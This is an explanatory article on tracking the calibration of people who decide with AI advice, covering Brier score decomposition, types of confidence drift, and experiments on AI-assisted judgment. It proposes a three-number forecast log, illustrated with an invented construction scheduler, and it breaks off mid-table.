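# Tracking the calibration of people who decide with AI help: forecast logs, scoring rules and the detection of slow drift

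## What does it mean to be calibrated, and what would drift look like?

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. The idea comes mostly from weather forecasters, who have long attached probabilities to rain, and from psychologists, who ask people how sure they are of an answer and then count how often they are right. Calibration matters wherever a decision depends on how sure someone is, because a person who is too sure will skip checks worth making.

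Many people now make such judgments with advice from an AI system. Over months or years, this may leave them more or less confident than their accuracy warrants. This gradual change is called drift, and it may be too slow for anyone to notice. Detecting it requires a record of the probabilities a person gave before anyone knew the outcomes, scored once the outcomes are known.

A probability judgment expresses as a number how strongly a person believes a statement not yet known to be true or false. For scoring, the outcome is 1 if the statement turns out to be true and 0 if it turns out to be false. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research, take such a number to describe a state of mind, so there is no correct probability to compare it with. A 70% judgment that misses is therefore not a mistake in itself, since three in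 ten should miss. But if someone gives 70% to 10,000 unrelated statements and only 25 are true, the judgments are poorly calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues also treat calibration as a property of individuals. Most studies pool many volunteers to get enough data, and a pool can look well calibrated when half its members are too sure and the other half too cautious.

Take an invented decision maker, Agnes, who schedules building work for a construction firm. She logs about 400 judgments a year, and every one answers the same kind of question: will this happen by the planned date? The permit comes through in time or it does not. She also has an AI system that reads the same files and offers its own probability. In one quarter she records 100 judgments. She gives 90% to fifty events, of which 40 happen, and 30% to the other fifty, of which 10 happen. (A real log would hold more than two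 different numbers, but two keep the arithmetic short.)

Her forecasts are 10 percentage points too high in both groups, but she is overconfident only about the events she put at 90%. When she puts an event at 30%, she is in effect 70% sure that it will not happen. Since 80% of those events do not happen, she is underconfident about them.

### The Brier score and its parts

The usual score for such a log is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

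B = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Here N is the number of judgments, p the stated probability and y the outcome. Lower scores are better. A perfect record scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

Each of Agnes's 40 hits at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to her total, and each of the 10 misses adds 0.81, for a sum of 8.5. In the 30% group, the 10 events that happened add 0.49 each and the 40 that did not add 0.09 each, which also sums to 8.5. The total is 17 over 100 judgments, so her Brier score is 0.17. The formula in Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) counts "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles the score, so figures in older work can be twice as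 large.

A single number like 0.17 mixes several things. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it:

B = Σ (n/N)(p − f)² − Σ (n/N)(f − b)² + b(1 − b)

The sums run over the different probabilities the person used. For each probability, n is the number of judgments made at it and f is the fraction of those that came true. The base rate, b, is the fraction of all judgments in the log that came true, which is 0.5 for Agnes.

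- Calibration error measures the gap between what she stated and what happened: ½(0.9 − 0.8)² + ½(0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01. Technical papers call this "reliability", although a higher value is worse.
- Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to what happens than to what does not. It measures how far her groups differ from the base rate: ½(0.8 − 0.5)² + ½(0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09. The technical name is "resolution". It lowers the score, hence the minus sign.
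- The last term is the uncertainty of the events themselves, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and Agnes has no influence on it.

The sum is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17.

Siegert's derivation in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* makes the terms easier to grasp. If we replace each probability in Agnes's log with how often those events actually happened, so that every 90% becomes 80% and every 30% becomes 20%, her Brier score falls from 0.17 to 0.16. That improvement of 0.01 is the calibration error, which is what she could gain by relabelling her judgments. A log with 50% for every forecast scores 0.25, which is 0.09 worse than the corrected log. That difference is discrimination, or how much her sorting of the cases improves the score once the probabilities are corrected.

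Suppose Agnes has a colleague who knows that half of all jobs run on time and says 50% to every question. His calibration error is zero, but so is his discrimination, and his Brier score of 0.25 is much worse than hers. His forecasts can't help anyone decide which supplier to telephone. Brier warned in 1950 that close agreement between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. In his sample of ten forecasts, it rained on three of the days, so a forecaster unable to tell one day from another would have done best by saying 30% every time. That would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, against 0.19 for the actual forecasts.

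In the less familiar reverse case, another colleague gives 70% to every event that later happens and 30% to every event that does not. Her calibration is poor (an error of 0.09), but her discrimination is the maximum of 0.25 and her Brier score is 0.09. Anyone who noticed the pattern could read her 70% as "yes". Calibration alone is little guide to the value of a person's judgment, so a log has to include discrimination as well.

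When a log mixes different questions, part of the split depends on how someone happened to word them, a problem Lichtenstein and colleagues raised in connection with multiple-choice tests. Suppose Agnes had worded her fifty doubtful cases the other way round, as "will this be late?" Her 30% would become 70%, and 40 of the fifty would come true. The Brier score would still be 0.17 and the calibration error still 0.01. But 80% of the statements in each group would now come true, so discrimination would drop to zero and the uncertainty term to 0.16, even though her judgements were the same. She needs one fixed way of wording her questions, or her discrimination this year will not be comparable with last year's.

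### Three kinds of drift

Suppose that a few years earlier Agnes was perfectly calibrated, so events she called 80% likely happened 80% of the time, and events she called 20% likely happened 20% of the time. Her calibration could then drift in several ways. Each row below describes 100 judgments in two groups of fifty.

| Agnes's judgment | She states | Events that happen | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
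|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated at the start | 80% and 20% | 40 and 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Growing over-extremity | 90% and 10% | 40 and 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Upward shift | 90% and 30% | 40 and 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Loss of discrimination | 70% and 30% | 35 and 15 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Over-extremity means stating probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than one's accuracy warrants. Most people who worry that a confident adviser makes its users too sure of themselves have this change in mind. A shift moves all probabilities the same way, up or down. Agnes's 100 judgments from the quarter show an upward shift, which in her case means optimism about deadlines.

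The over-extreme and the shifted log have the same Brier score and the same calibration error, because squaring removes the direction of the gap. Lichtenstein and colleagues complained in 1976 that none of the measures then in use distinguished overconfidence from underconfidence. The simplest remedy is to look at the groups one by one, and another is to fit a line. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) uses a model that converts probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and relates the log-odds of the event to the log-odds of the stated probability. Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 indicates over-extremity, and a negative intercept indicates probabilities that are too high across the board. Agnes's over-extreme log has a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of 0, while her shifted log has a slope of 0.91 and an intercept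 of −0.61.

Real over-extremity can be much worse than hers. In that experiment, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells, and half of the images did. In the opening round, before they saw any AI output, they were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their answers were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. Their slope averaged about 0.28, which means that when they said 90%, the true chance was nearer two in three. Calibration error was about 0.065 and discrimination was between 0.047 and 0.059. Together, these figures imply a Brier score of roughly 0.26, no better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every image, so their excess certainty cancelled the value of what they knew.

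Brier published a series of 85 rain forecasts that seem to show a strong shift. Rain followed only half of the forecasts between 80% and 100%, and one in ten of those between 20% and 39%. The forecaster could tell wetter days from drier ones but gave probabilities that were too high at every level, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

Such advice doesn't help with a loss of discrimination. Suppose Agnes stops reading the files closely and becomes genuinely less sure. She now says 70% and 30%, and events happen at those rates. Her calibration is still perfect, so anyone who tracked only calibration would see no problem. Yet her Brier score has risen from 0.16 to 0.21, five times the increase from either of the other drifts in the table. The forecast-verification specialists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle but cannot improve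 discrimination. Agnes's manager can learn to read her 90% as 80%, but he can't recover distinctions she never made. Loss of discrimination therefore seems the most serious of the three drifts, though it is also the hardest to attribute to the person, because discrimination also falls when the events themselves become harder to predict.

### Why memory cannot stand in for a record

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that an attentive person would feel this drift. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that anyone whose probabilities obey the rules of probability theory, and who updates them by those rules, expects to be well calibrated. They expect this whether or not they are calibrated, so feeling about as sure as they should be is no evidence either way. Single surprises don't help much either, because Agnes's 90% group differs from a calibrated one by only five events in fifty.

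If she instead judged the year's predictions from memory, the result would be unreliable, because people misremember their predictions in a consistent direction. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students at two Israeli universities for the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China or the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. They later asked the students, without warning, to recall their numbers or, failing that, to reconstruct them. When asked three to six months later, 84% of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. When asked two weeks later, 67% did. The effect was weaker for events they believed had not happened, where only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, a split that chance could easily produce.

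The line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers implies that a student who had given 10% to an event that then happened would remember having said about 58%. The original predictions contained some bad surprises. For example, the students thought that one in ten of the events they had called "impossible" had happened. In the predictions they remembered, events below 30% hardly ever happened. If Agnes misremembered her quarter as these students typically did, her Brier score would look nearly twice as good, at about 0.09 instead of 0.17.

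The distortion is an even bigger problem for tracking drift, because it would make both of the years she compares look better than they were. The gap between 67% and 84% suggests that the distortion grows with time, though the difference is on the edge of statistical significance. If it does grow, it would improve the older year's results more, and she might see a decline that never took place.

Later work supports the basic finding, with smaller effects. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, had 416 people predict their accuracy in a memory task and recall that prediction at the end of the same session. Their recollections had moved towards their actual performance by an average of 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the group. People can make this error without feeling that they knew the outcome all along. In *Older and younger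 adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' recalled expectations moved towards the outcome even though they rated that outcome as less foreseeable than they had beforehand.

Making a prediction offers little protection against the bias. Fischhoff and Beyth also tested students who had never given probabilities and had to reconstruct what they would have said, and their bias was about the same as that of students who had given them. A prospective log, a dated record of probabilities that the person enters before the outcome is known, does protect against it. The log also fixes which judgments are included. Someone who reconstructs their judgments a year later will recall the memorable cases, but calibration at 90% depends on all fifty events, including the deliveries that arrived on time and that nobody thought about again.

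People who take AI advice can also misremember whose judgment it was. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people produce ideas and sentences, some alone and some with a chatbot, and asked them a week later which was which. When the AI had supplied the idea and the person had written it up, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than for work done alone. Participants also overestimated their accuracy. Nobody seems to have run the same test on probabilities, but if Agnes moves from 60% to 80% after reading the AI's estimate, it is unwise to count on her remembering the 60% a week later. So her unaided judgment, the probability she gives before seeing the advice, also has to go into the log as soon as she gives it.

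## Does working with AI change how sure people are?

Working with AI does change how sure people are, at least within a single session. In experiments, people's confidence shifts after they see an AI's answers, and some of the shift remains when they work alone again. Whether this leaves a person better or worse calibrated depends on how confident the AI appears and how accurate the person is. The evidence that AI makes people overconfident in general is weaker than some headlines suggest.

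Some experiments track confidence in unaided judgments, and others track confidence in the answers people give after seeing the AI's advice. If Agnes becomes too sure of her aided judgments, the problem may disappear when she stops using the AI, but a change in her unaided judgments would remain.

### Confidence in one's own judgment

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to judge from short profiles, with details such as age and occupation, whether each person described earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants rated how sure they were from 51% to 100%. They judged 40 profiles alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. In the middle stage they answered before seeing the AI's output, so the researchers could track unaided confidence throughout. The AI judged 80% of its profiles correctly and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was close to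 calibrated. Participants were right 64% of the time on their own.

The researchers measured how far each person's average confidence was from 80.4%. This distance shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations during the AI stage. In the final stage, without the AI, it was still 0.3 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Accuracy did not change. It made no clear difference whether the AI advised the person, had an equal say or made the decision while the person watched.

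Half of the participants learned after every profile whether they had been right, and their confidence moved less than that of the other half. During the AI stage, the distance shrank by 0.32 standard deviations with feedback and 0.53 without it. Afterwards, 0.18 of the reduction remained with feedback, which could have been chance, and 0.41 remained without it.

During the AI stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence level worsened their calibration. This is mostly arithmetic, since someone who is right 64% of the time and goes from 72% to 76% confident widens the gap between confidence and accuracy from 8 points to 12. Another 25 participants were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards its level improved their calibration.

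The main weakness of this design is that every participant saw an AI. People may become more confident with practice at any task, and since most of these participants were less confident than the AI, practice alone would have brought them closer to it. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began above the AI's level came down, but people with unusually high first measurements tend to come down on the second anyway. The comparison between people with and without feedback doesn't show that the AI caused the change either, because feedback could restrain confidence whether or not an AI is involved. The results are consistent with people copying an AI's confidence, but they could have other causes.

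The blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* makes a cleaner comparison because it varied only how the AI's certainty was presented. After the opening round, the 300 novices judged 100 more images, seeing the AI's answer after each judgment. They then judged a final set with no AI and no feedback. The participants knew that the AI was 94% accurate. One group of 100 saw the AI's original probabilities, which were cautious because its developers had trained it on human probability judgments. A second group saw those probabilities corrected to match the AI's real accuracy, and more than 80% of the corrected values were either at most 10% or at least 90%. The third group saw the AI's answer for each cell without a probability.

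Only the group with the cautious display, which understated the machine's accuracy, became better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, and its log-odds slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55. By the end, when these participants said 90%, the true chance was about 77%, up from about two in three. The other two groups barely changed, including the one whose display was calibrated to the machine's accuracy.

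The participants did not learn which cells they should be more certain about. Discrimination rose by 0.010 in the cautious-display group, which was not clearly more than in the other two groups. After removing each person's general level of certainty from the data, the researchers found only a slight improvement in how people spread their certainty across cells, and it was about the same in all three groups. People seem to have lowered their certainty on all their answers, much as Agnes would if she relabelled her 90% as 80%.

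The very certain display did not make the novices in this experiment more extreme, although it should have if people copy an AI's confidence. The novices were already too extreme, but they still had plenty of room to become more so, because the AI gave near-certain answers far more often than they did. Given this result and the lack of a control group in the income experiment, it is too early to say that a confident AI generally makes people's unaided judgments overconfident.

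### Confidence in the aided answer

People's confidence moves closer to the AI's after they see its advice. In the income experiment, 90 of the participants gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction, and then answered again. Their average confidence was about 8 percentage points away from the AI's for the first answer and only 3 points away for the second. When the second answer went against the AI, the gap was about 7 points. Some of this shift is sensible, because a person who adopts the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time should be about 80% sure of it.

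Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. Participants chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise their response after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

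| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised accuracy by 13 points without changing confidence. Adding the explanation then raised confidence by a fifth of a point on the 1-to-5 scale, with no change in accuracy. That extra confidence may be unwarranted, but the rise was small and so was the sample. The explanation also always came last, so a third look at the puzzle might have made people surer without it. Because the confidence ratings have no fixed meaning as probabilities, the experiment can't show whether people ended up better or worse calibrated than they began.

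When people's own answers conflicted with the AI's, each additional point of confidence they had before seeing its answer was also associated with about 42% lower odds of switching to it. If Agnes becomes too sure of her unaided judgments, she may therefore make less use of good advice.

People also misjudge how well they have done with an AI's help. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which people answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test and then estimated how many they had got right. In the first study, 246 people had to consult ChatGPT at least once per question. On average, they got 13.0 questions right but estimated 16.5. According to the researchers' statistical model, they overestimated their scores more than 3,543 people who had answered the same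 questions without AI in an earlier study.

The second study recruited its own comparison group and offered extra money for accurate estimates. Its results are less alarming:

| Second study | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated correct answers | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence when right (0 to 100) | 86 | 78 |
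| Confidence when wrong (0 to 100) | 83 | 73 |

Both groups overestimated their scores by almost the same amount. Aalto University announced the research under the headline *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, but the second study suggests that people overestimate their performance on these questions with or without AI. The AI group's confidence ratings were also closer to its accuracy. Read as percentages, the ratings averaged about 85% with ChatGPT, against an accuracy of 67%, a gap of about 18 points. Without AI, they averaged about 75%, against an accuracy of 49%, a gap of about 27 points. This is a rough calculation, because participants rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain" rather than giving a probability.

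Neither group could tell its right answers from its wrong ones very well. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it. Guessing would give 50%.

### Forecasts of real events

Most of Agnes's judgments are about future events, and fewer experiments test judgments of that kind. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, had 991 people forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including a stock index, the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean and the rouble's exchange rate. One group could consult a version of GPT-4 told to follow the habits of the best human forecasters. Another group could consult a version told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group had an older, weaker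 model that gave no forecasts.

Both groups with GPT-4 did better than the control group. The well-instructed assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, a difference that could be chance. The overconfident assistant's similar benefit is surprising because it gave much worse forecasts when the researchers asked it directly. Its answers missed the truth by 13% to 471%, compared with 4% to 55% for the other assistant.

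A question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network explains part of the result. Many participants seem to have confused this number with the price of Bitcoin, and the overconfident assistant happened to steer people towards much larger numbers, which were closer to the truth. With that question excluded, the well-instructed assistant reduced error by about 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that a conversation about numbers and uncertainty may help people even when the numbers are poor. They also acknowledge that they can't rule out that assistants do harm, because the study had no group without AI.

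The experiment measured how far people's forecasts on the six questions were from the truth, but not how sure people were of them. The results show that an overconfident adviser can still be useful, but they provide little evidence about calibration, because a forecaster can get closer to the truth and become overconfident at the same time.

A widely reported experiment with managers seems to show the opposite. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (*Harvard Business Review*), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) report that nearly 300 managers and executives looked at Nvidia's recent share prices and predicted the price a month later. Half then consulted ChatGPT, the other half discussed the stock with one another, and everyone could revise their forecast. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts got worse, while the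 managers who talked to their peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

All three hundred people were forecasting the same number, which limits what the sample can show about calibration. Suppose that 150 perfectly calibrated people each give an 80% chance that a share price will rise. One time in five it will fall, and all 150 will be wrong. Anyone who scored them that month would find 80% confidence and no correct answers, and would conclude that they were wildly overconfident. The other four times, all 150 would be right and would look underconfident. Recruiting another thousand people would not help, because they would all share the same outcome.

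If r is the correlation between the results of any two forecasts, then N forecasts tell us about as much about calibration as this number of independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

If everyone gives the same answer to the same yes-or-no question, r is 1 and 300 forecasts count as one. The managers predicted different prices, so their errors were not identical, but even if r were 0.5, their 300 forecasts would count as only two.

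The experiment compared groups of people, so it gives evidence that talking to ChatGPT and talking to colleagues moved them in different directions. Since nobody worked alone, it can't show how much of the difference came from ChatGPT and how much from the calming influence of colleagues. It also can't establish that the extra confidence was unwarranted, or that ChatGPT users would do worse in other months. If Nvidia's price had jumped, the same optimism would have looked like good judgment. The same concern applies to the 991 forecasters, because their results rest on only six outcomes, one of which changed the ranking of the two assistants.

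### Why confidence might move

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these changes, and each would leave a different trace in a log like Agnes's.

One explanation is that people copy the AI's confidence, as they are known to copy the confidence of human partners. Agnes's unaided probabilities would then move towards the AI's usual level of certainty, whether higher or lower than her own, and her discrimination would stay the same. In the blood-cell experiment, the group with the cautious display changed in this way but the group with the very certain display did not, so copying is at best part of the explanation. Perhaps people learn from an accurate AI that 70% is an acceptable answer more easily than they move from 90% to 97%.

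Another explanation is that people mistake fluent detail for evidence. This would mainly inflate Agnes's aided judgments, whether or not the AI was right. The visual puzzles fit this account. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of the field, describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants that also fit it. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in an AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Parra-Moyano and colleagues likewise suggest that managers deferred to ChatGPT as an authority, although their experiment did not test this separately.

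Detail can also be real evidence. Cohen and colleagues ran another experiment with 80 people and law school logic questions, on which the AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, while people who also saw its written explanations scored 72.5%, better than the AI itself. When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations found the correct answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who didn't. A reader can check a verbal argument step by step, which may be harder with a description of shapes. If Agnes's AI explains why a permit will be late, the explanation might contain real information about the permit office or only sound as if it does. Her log can help her tell which, because useful explanations should improve the discrimination of her aided judgments.

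It is plausible that people also credit themselves with the AI's accuracy, but there is little direct evidence that they do. After months of good joint results, Agnes might overrate her own judgment, and her unaided judgments would become over-extreme. In their first study, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how many of the 20 questions they could solve without AI. The average answer was 11.6 both before and after the session, so an hour of success with ChatGPT did not raise people's opinion of their own ability. After the session, they believed that ChatGPT alone would have solved about 18 questions, when it averaged 13.7. At least on this task, people seem to have overestimated their joint score because they overrated ChatGPT.

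In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, every group did better than it had predicted, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group that used an AI with no other intervention. The paper's test across all five groups found no significant difference in this gap. But a direct comparison of the no-AI and AI-only groups would be close to the usual threshold for significance, so AI use may have slightly reduced how much people underestimated themselves.

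The most hopeful explanation is that people learn from the uncertainty an AI states. If an AI gives 55% for one delivery and 95% for another, Agnes can learn which cases are hard, and using that information should improve her discrimination. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) showed that people can quickly learn how an AI's stated confidence relates to its accuracy. The 200 participants judged whether an AI was right from its stated confidence alone, and after every trial they found out whether it was. The AI was right half the time. In some groups it was overconfident or underconfident, and in one group it was more often right when it stated low confidence.

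Within 50 trials, people working with the overconfident AI went from 55% to 87% correct judgments, and people working with the underconfident one went from 62% to 88%. The reversed scale was harder: accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never really learned the pattern. The researchers fitted a learning model to the answers and estimated that people began with too much trust, taking a stated confidence of 50% to mean that the AI was right about 65% of the time.

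These people were learning about the AI, which is a different skill from judging their own accuracy. The AI's confidence also separated its right answers from its wrong ones unusually well, so an ideal observer could have scored 97%. Participants in the blood-cell experiment could have used the AI's probabilities to learn which images were difficult, but they showed no sign of doing so. People may need more than 100 examples, or some instruction, to learn to sort their own cases better.

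### From one session to several months

Most of these experiments took less than an hour. The exception, a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues that Koch summarises, followed 994 students over a school term. Students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot later did 17% worse without it than students who had never had one. Koch reports the students' test performance but not how sure they were. The blood-cell researchers say they can't tell how long their effect lasts.

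Short experiments are good at detecting fast changes. In the income experiment, people's average confidence moved towards the AI's soon after the AI appeared, and the shift had partly faded by the final stage. If AI influences people at work in this way, Agnes's log would show a step when she starts using the system, and perhaps another when an update makes it sound more or less certain, but no gradual drift. But a bias that grew by half a percentage point a month would be invisible in a one-hour session and would reach 12 points in two years. The effect might also disappear overnight. The sessions described here fit any of these patterns, so they give good reason to look for drift but no estimate of its speed.

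Slower feedback is another reason these results may not apply to ordinary work. Participants who corrected for a misleading AI learned within seconds whether each judgment was right. Agnes finds out about a permit weeks later, when she has made dozens of other judgments and may not remember how sure she was. Her situation is closer to that of the participants without feedback, whose confidence moved further towards the AI's and stayed there longer. Unlike those participants, who were online volunteers judging strangers' incomes, she knows her trade and has to deal with the delays. This might protect her, but none of these experiments tested it.

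AI systems have also become far stronger since Fernandes and colleagues ran their studies, when ChatGPT solved about 68% of the logic questions. If a newer model helped people solve 19 of the 20, the same estimate of 17 would be too low. People can therefore go from overestimating to underestimating their scores when the software improves, even if their own habits stay the same. An average from a 2024 experiment is a poor guide to whether Agnes is too sure of her aided judgments today.

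## What should be recorded to separate the person's judgment from the AI's?

Agnes's final probabilities may improve over the years because she judges better, because the AI does, or because she has learned when to follow it. They can also improve while her own judgment gets worse. She can't tell which has happened from a log of only her final probabilities. She needs to record three numbers for each event: her probability before she sees the AI's advice, the AI's probability, and her final probability.

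### A test in two weather offices

Weather forecasters tried keeping such a record more than fifty years ago. The US National Weather Service gave its forecasters machine-made forecasts, known as guidance, to consult before they issued their own. One guidance system, PEATMOS, produced rain probabilities by combining a physical model of the atmosphere with statistics on how often rain had followed each of the model's outputs. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) tested how this guidance affected forecasters' judgment. Nine forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle took part between December 1972 and March 1973.

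Whenever one of the forecasters was on public forecasting duty, they studied everything available except the guidance and gave a probability of rain. They then read the guidance and gave a second probability, which Murphy and Winkler took to be the official forecast. The Great Falls office did this for five places and the Seattle office for two, each time for three periods ahead. Since the guidance was the only new information between the two forecasts, any change could reasonably be attributed to it.

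On average, the forecasters moved their forecasts 18% of the way toward the guidance in Great Falls and 20% in Seattle. Their scores before and after seeing it were "virtually identical". The guidance scored slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls and worse in Seattle, where its average probability of rain was 43%. The Seattle forecasters' average was 35% both times.

The first forecasts make these results informative. The official forecasts in Seattle beat the machine's, but that alone would not show whether the forecasters had improved on its guidance or hardly used it. Their first forecasts show that they would have beaten the machine without its help.

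Murphy and Winkler warned that showing the guidance last probably understated its effect, because the forecasters had already considered all the other evidence and the guidance had less to add. On an ordinary day, a forecaster might look at the guidance first and interpret everything else in light of it. The forecasters may also have had good reason to discount it, because mountains strongly influence rain in both regions and the system did not yet handle local effects well. The 20% is best understood as what this guidance added at the end of the process.

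A recent experiment suggests that an AI's influence can depend on when people read its output. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people rate four Amazon products after reading a description, an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves. The summary moved ratings by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had a similar influence in either position. Rating products is very different from forecasting, but if Agnes changes the order in which she reads things, her log may seem to show a change in how much she relies on the AI when only her routine has changed.

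### What goes into an entry

Research on AI advice now commonly uses the same sequence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs at once, describes the three-stage design as a classic framework that researchers have widely adopted. Agnes needs a few more fields, because nobody will hand her the outcomes at the end of the session. An invented entry might look like this:

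| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The city issues the crane permit for the Mill Street job by 14 May |
| How it will be settled | The issue date printed on the permit |
| Date of entry | 2 April |
| Unaided judgment | 50% |
| AI advice and model version | 90%, version 3.1 |
| Aided judgment | 58% |
| Decision taken | Books the crane for 18 May, with no backup |

The software should hide the AI's probability until she has saved her own. She has to write down in advance how the event will be settled, because "on time" is easy to argue about afterwards. The entry should include the model version, because the supplier may replace the system without telling her. It should also include her decision, partly because the decision can change the outcome, for instance if a worrying forecast makes her call the permit office. If the AI normally answers in prose, she should ask it for a probability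 in the same words every time, so that its forecasts can be scored.

Agnes's unaided judgment is also useful for making the decision, because she may know things that the AI doesn't, such as which official is on leave. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) therefore treats the best decision as depending on both the AI's confidence and the confidence the person had before seeing it. The best response to an AI forecast of 70% may differ depending on whether Agnes started at 30% or 80%. If she records both numbers, she can eventually check how often the event happens in each case.

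### Measuring how far she moves

Weight on advice is how far a person moves from the unaided judgment towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between them:

w = (aided − unaided) / (AI's advice − unaided)

For the crane permit, this is (58 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.2, about the same as for the weather forecasters. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The forecasters moved less than the average in these experiments, as one might expect of experts who saw the advice last.

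The formula is unreliable when the two numbers are close. If Agnes says 50%, the AI says 52% and she ends at 55%, her weight on advice is 2.5, even though she moved only five points. If she and the AI agree exactly, the weight can't be calculated. Researchers often exclude cases with small gaps and cap extreme values, but these choices can change the result a lot.

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people play a city manager who forecasts things like the number of applications for a grant. When advice was labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, the average weight people gave it was 0.38 if the researchers excluded cases where the person and the advice differed by less than five units, capped each weight between 0 and 1, and averaged within each person first. For the same people and advice, the weight was 0.65 if they fitted a single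 weight to all the forecasts together, which gives large disagreements more influence.

Agnes should choose one method at the start and keep it. The fitted weight suits her better, because small gaps hardly affect it and she doesn't have to discard anything:

w = Σ (aided − unaided)(AI − unaided) / Σ (AI − unaided)²

Even if measured well, an average weight of 0.2 could mean that she moves a fifth of the way toward the AI's number every time, or that she adopts it one time in five and otherwise ignores it. The second habit is common enough to look for. In the Amazon experiment, between 46% and 60% of ratings did not change after people read the AI summary, depending on the question and on whether the reviews agreed with it.

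The average also doesn't show whether Agnes moves in the right cases. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorts people's decisions by whether they followed or overrode the AI and whether the AI was right. For probabilities, Agnes can calculate one weight for the events where the AI was closer to the outcome than she was and another for the events where she was closer. A single case means little, but over a few hundred the first weight should be higher than the second.

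In Cohen and colleagues' experiments with law school questions, written explanations raised people's agreement with the AI's correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2% and also helped them recover from its wrong ones. An overall agreement rate would not have shown these two improvements separately.

### Finding the source of a change

Suppose Agnes logs 400 judgments a year for three years. She also scores a simple rule, which she never updates, that uses the past on-time rate for each kind of job as its forecast. The figures below are invented. The first four rows are Brier scores, so lower is better. For now, we assume that the changes in them are too large to be chance.

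| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnes, unaided | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.190 |
| AI | 0.170 | 0.140 | 0.120 |
| Agnes, aided | 0.156 | 0.145 | 0.128 |
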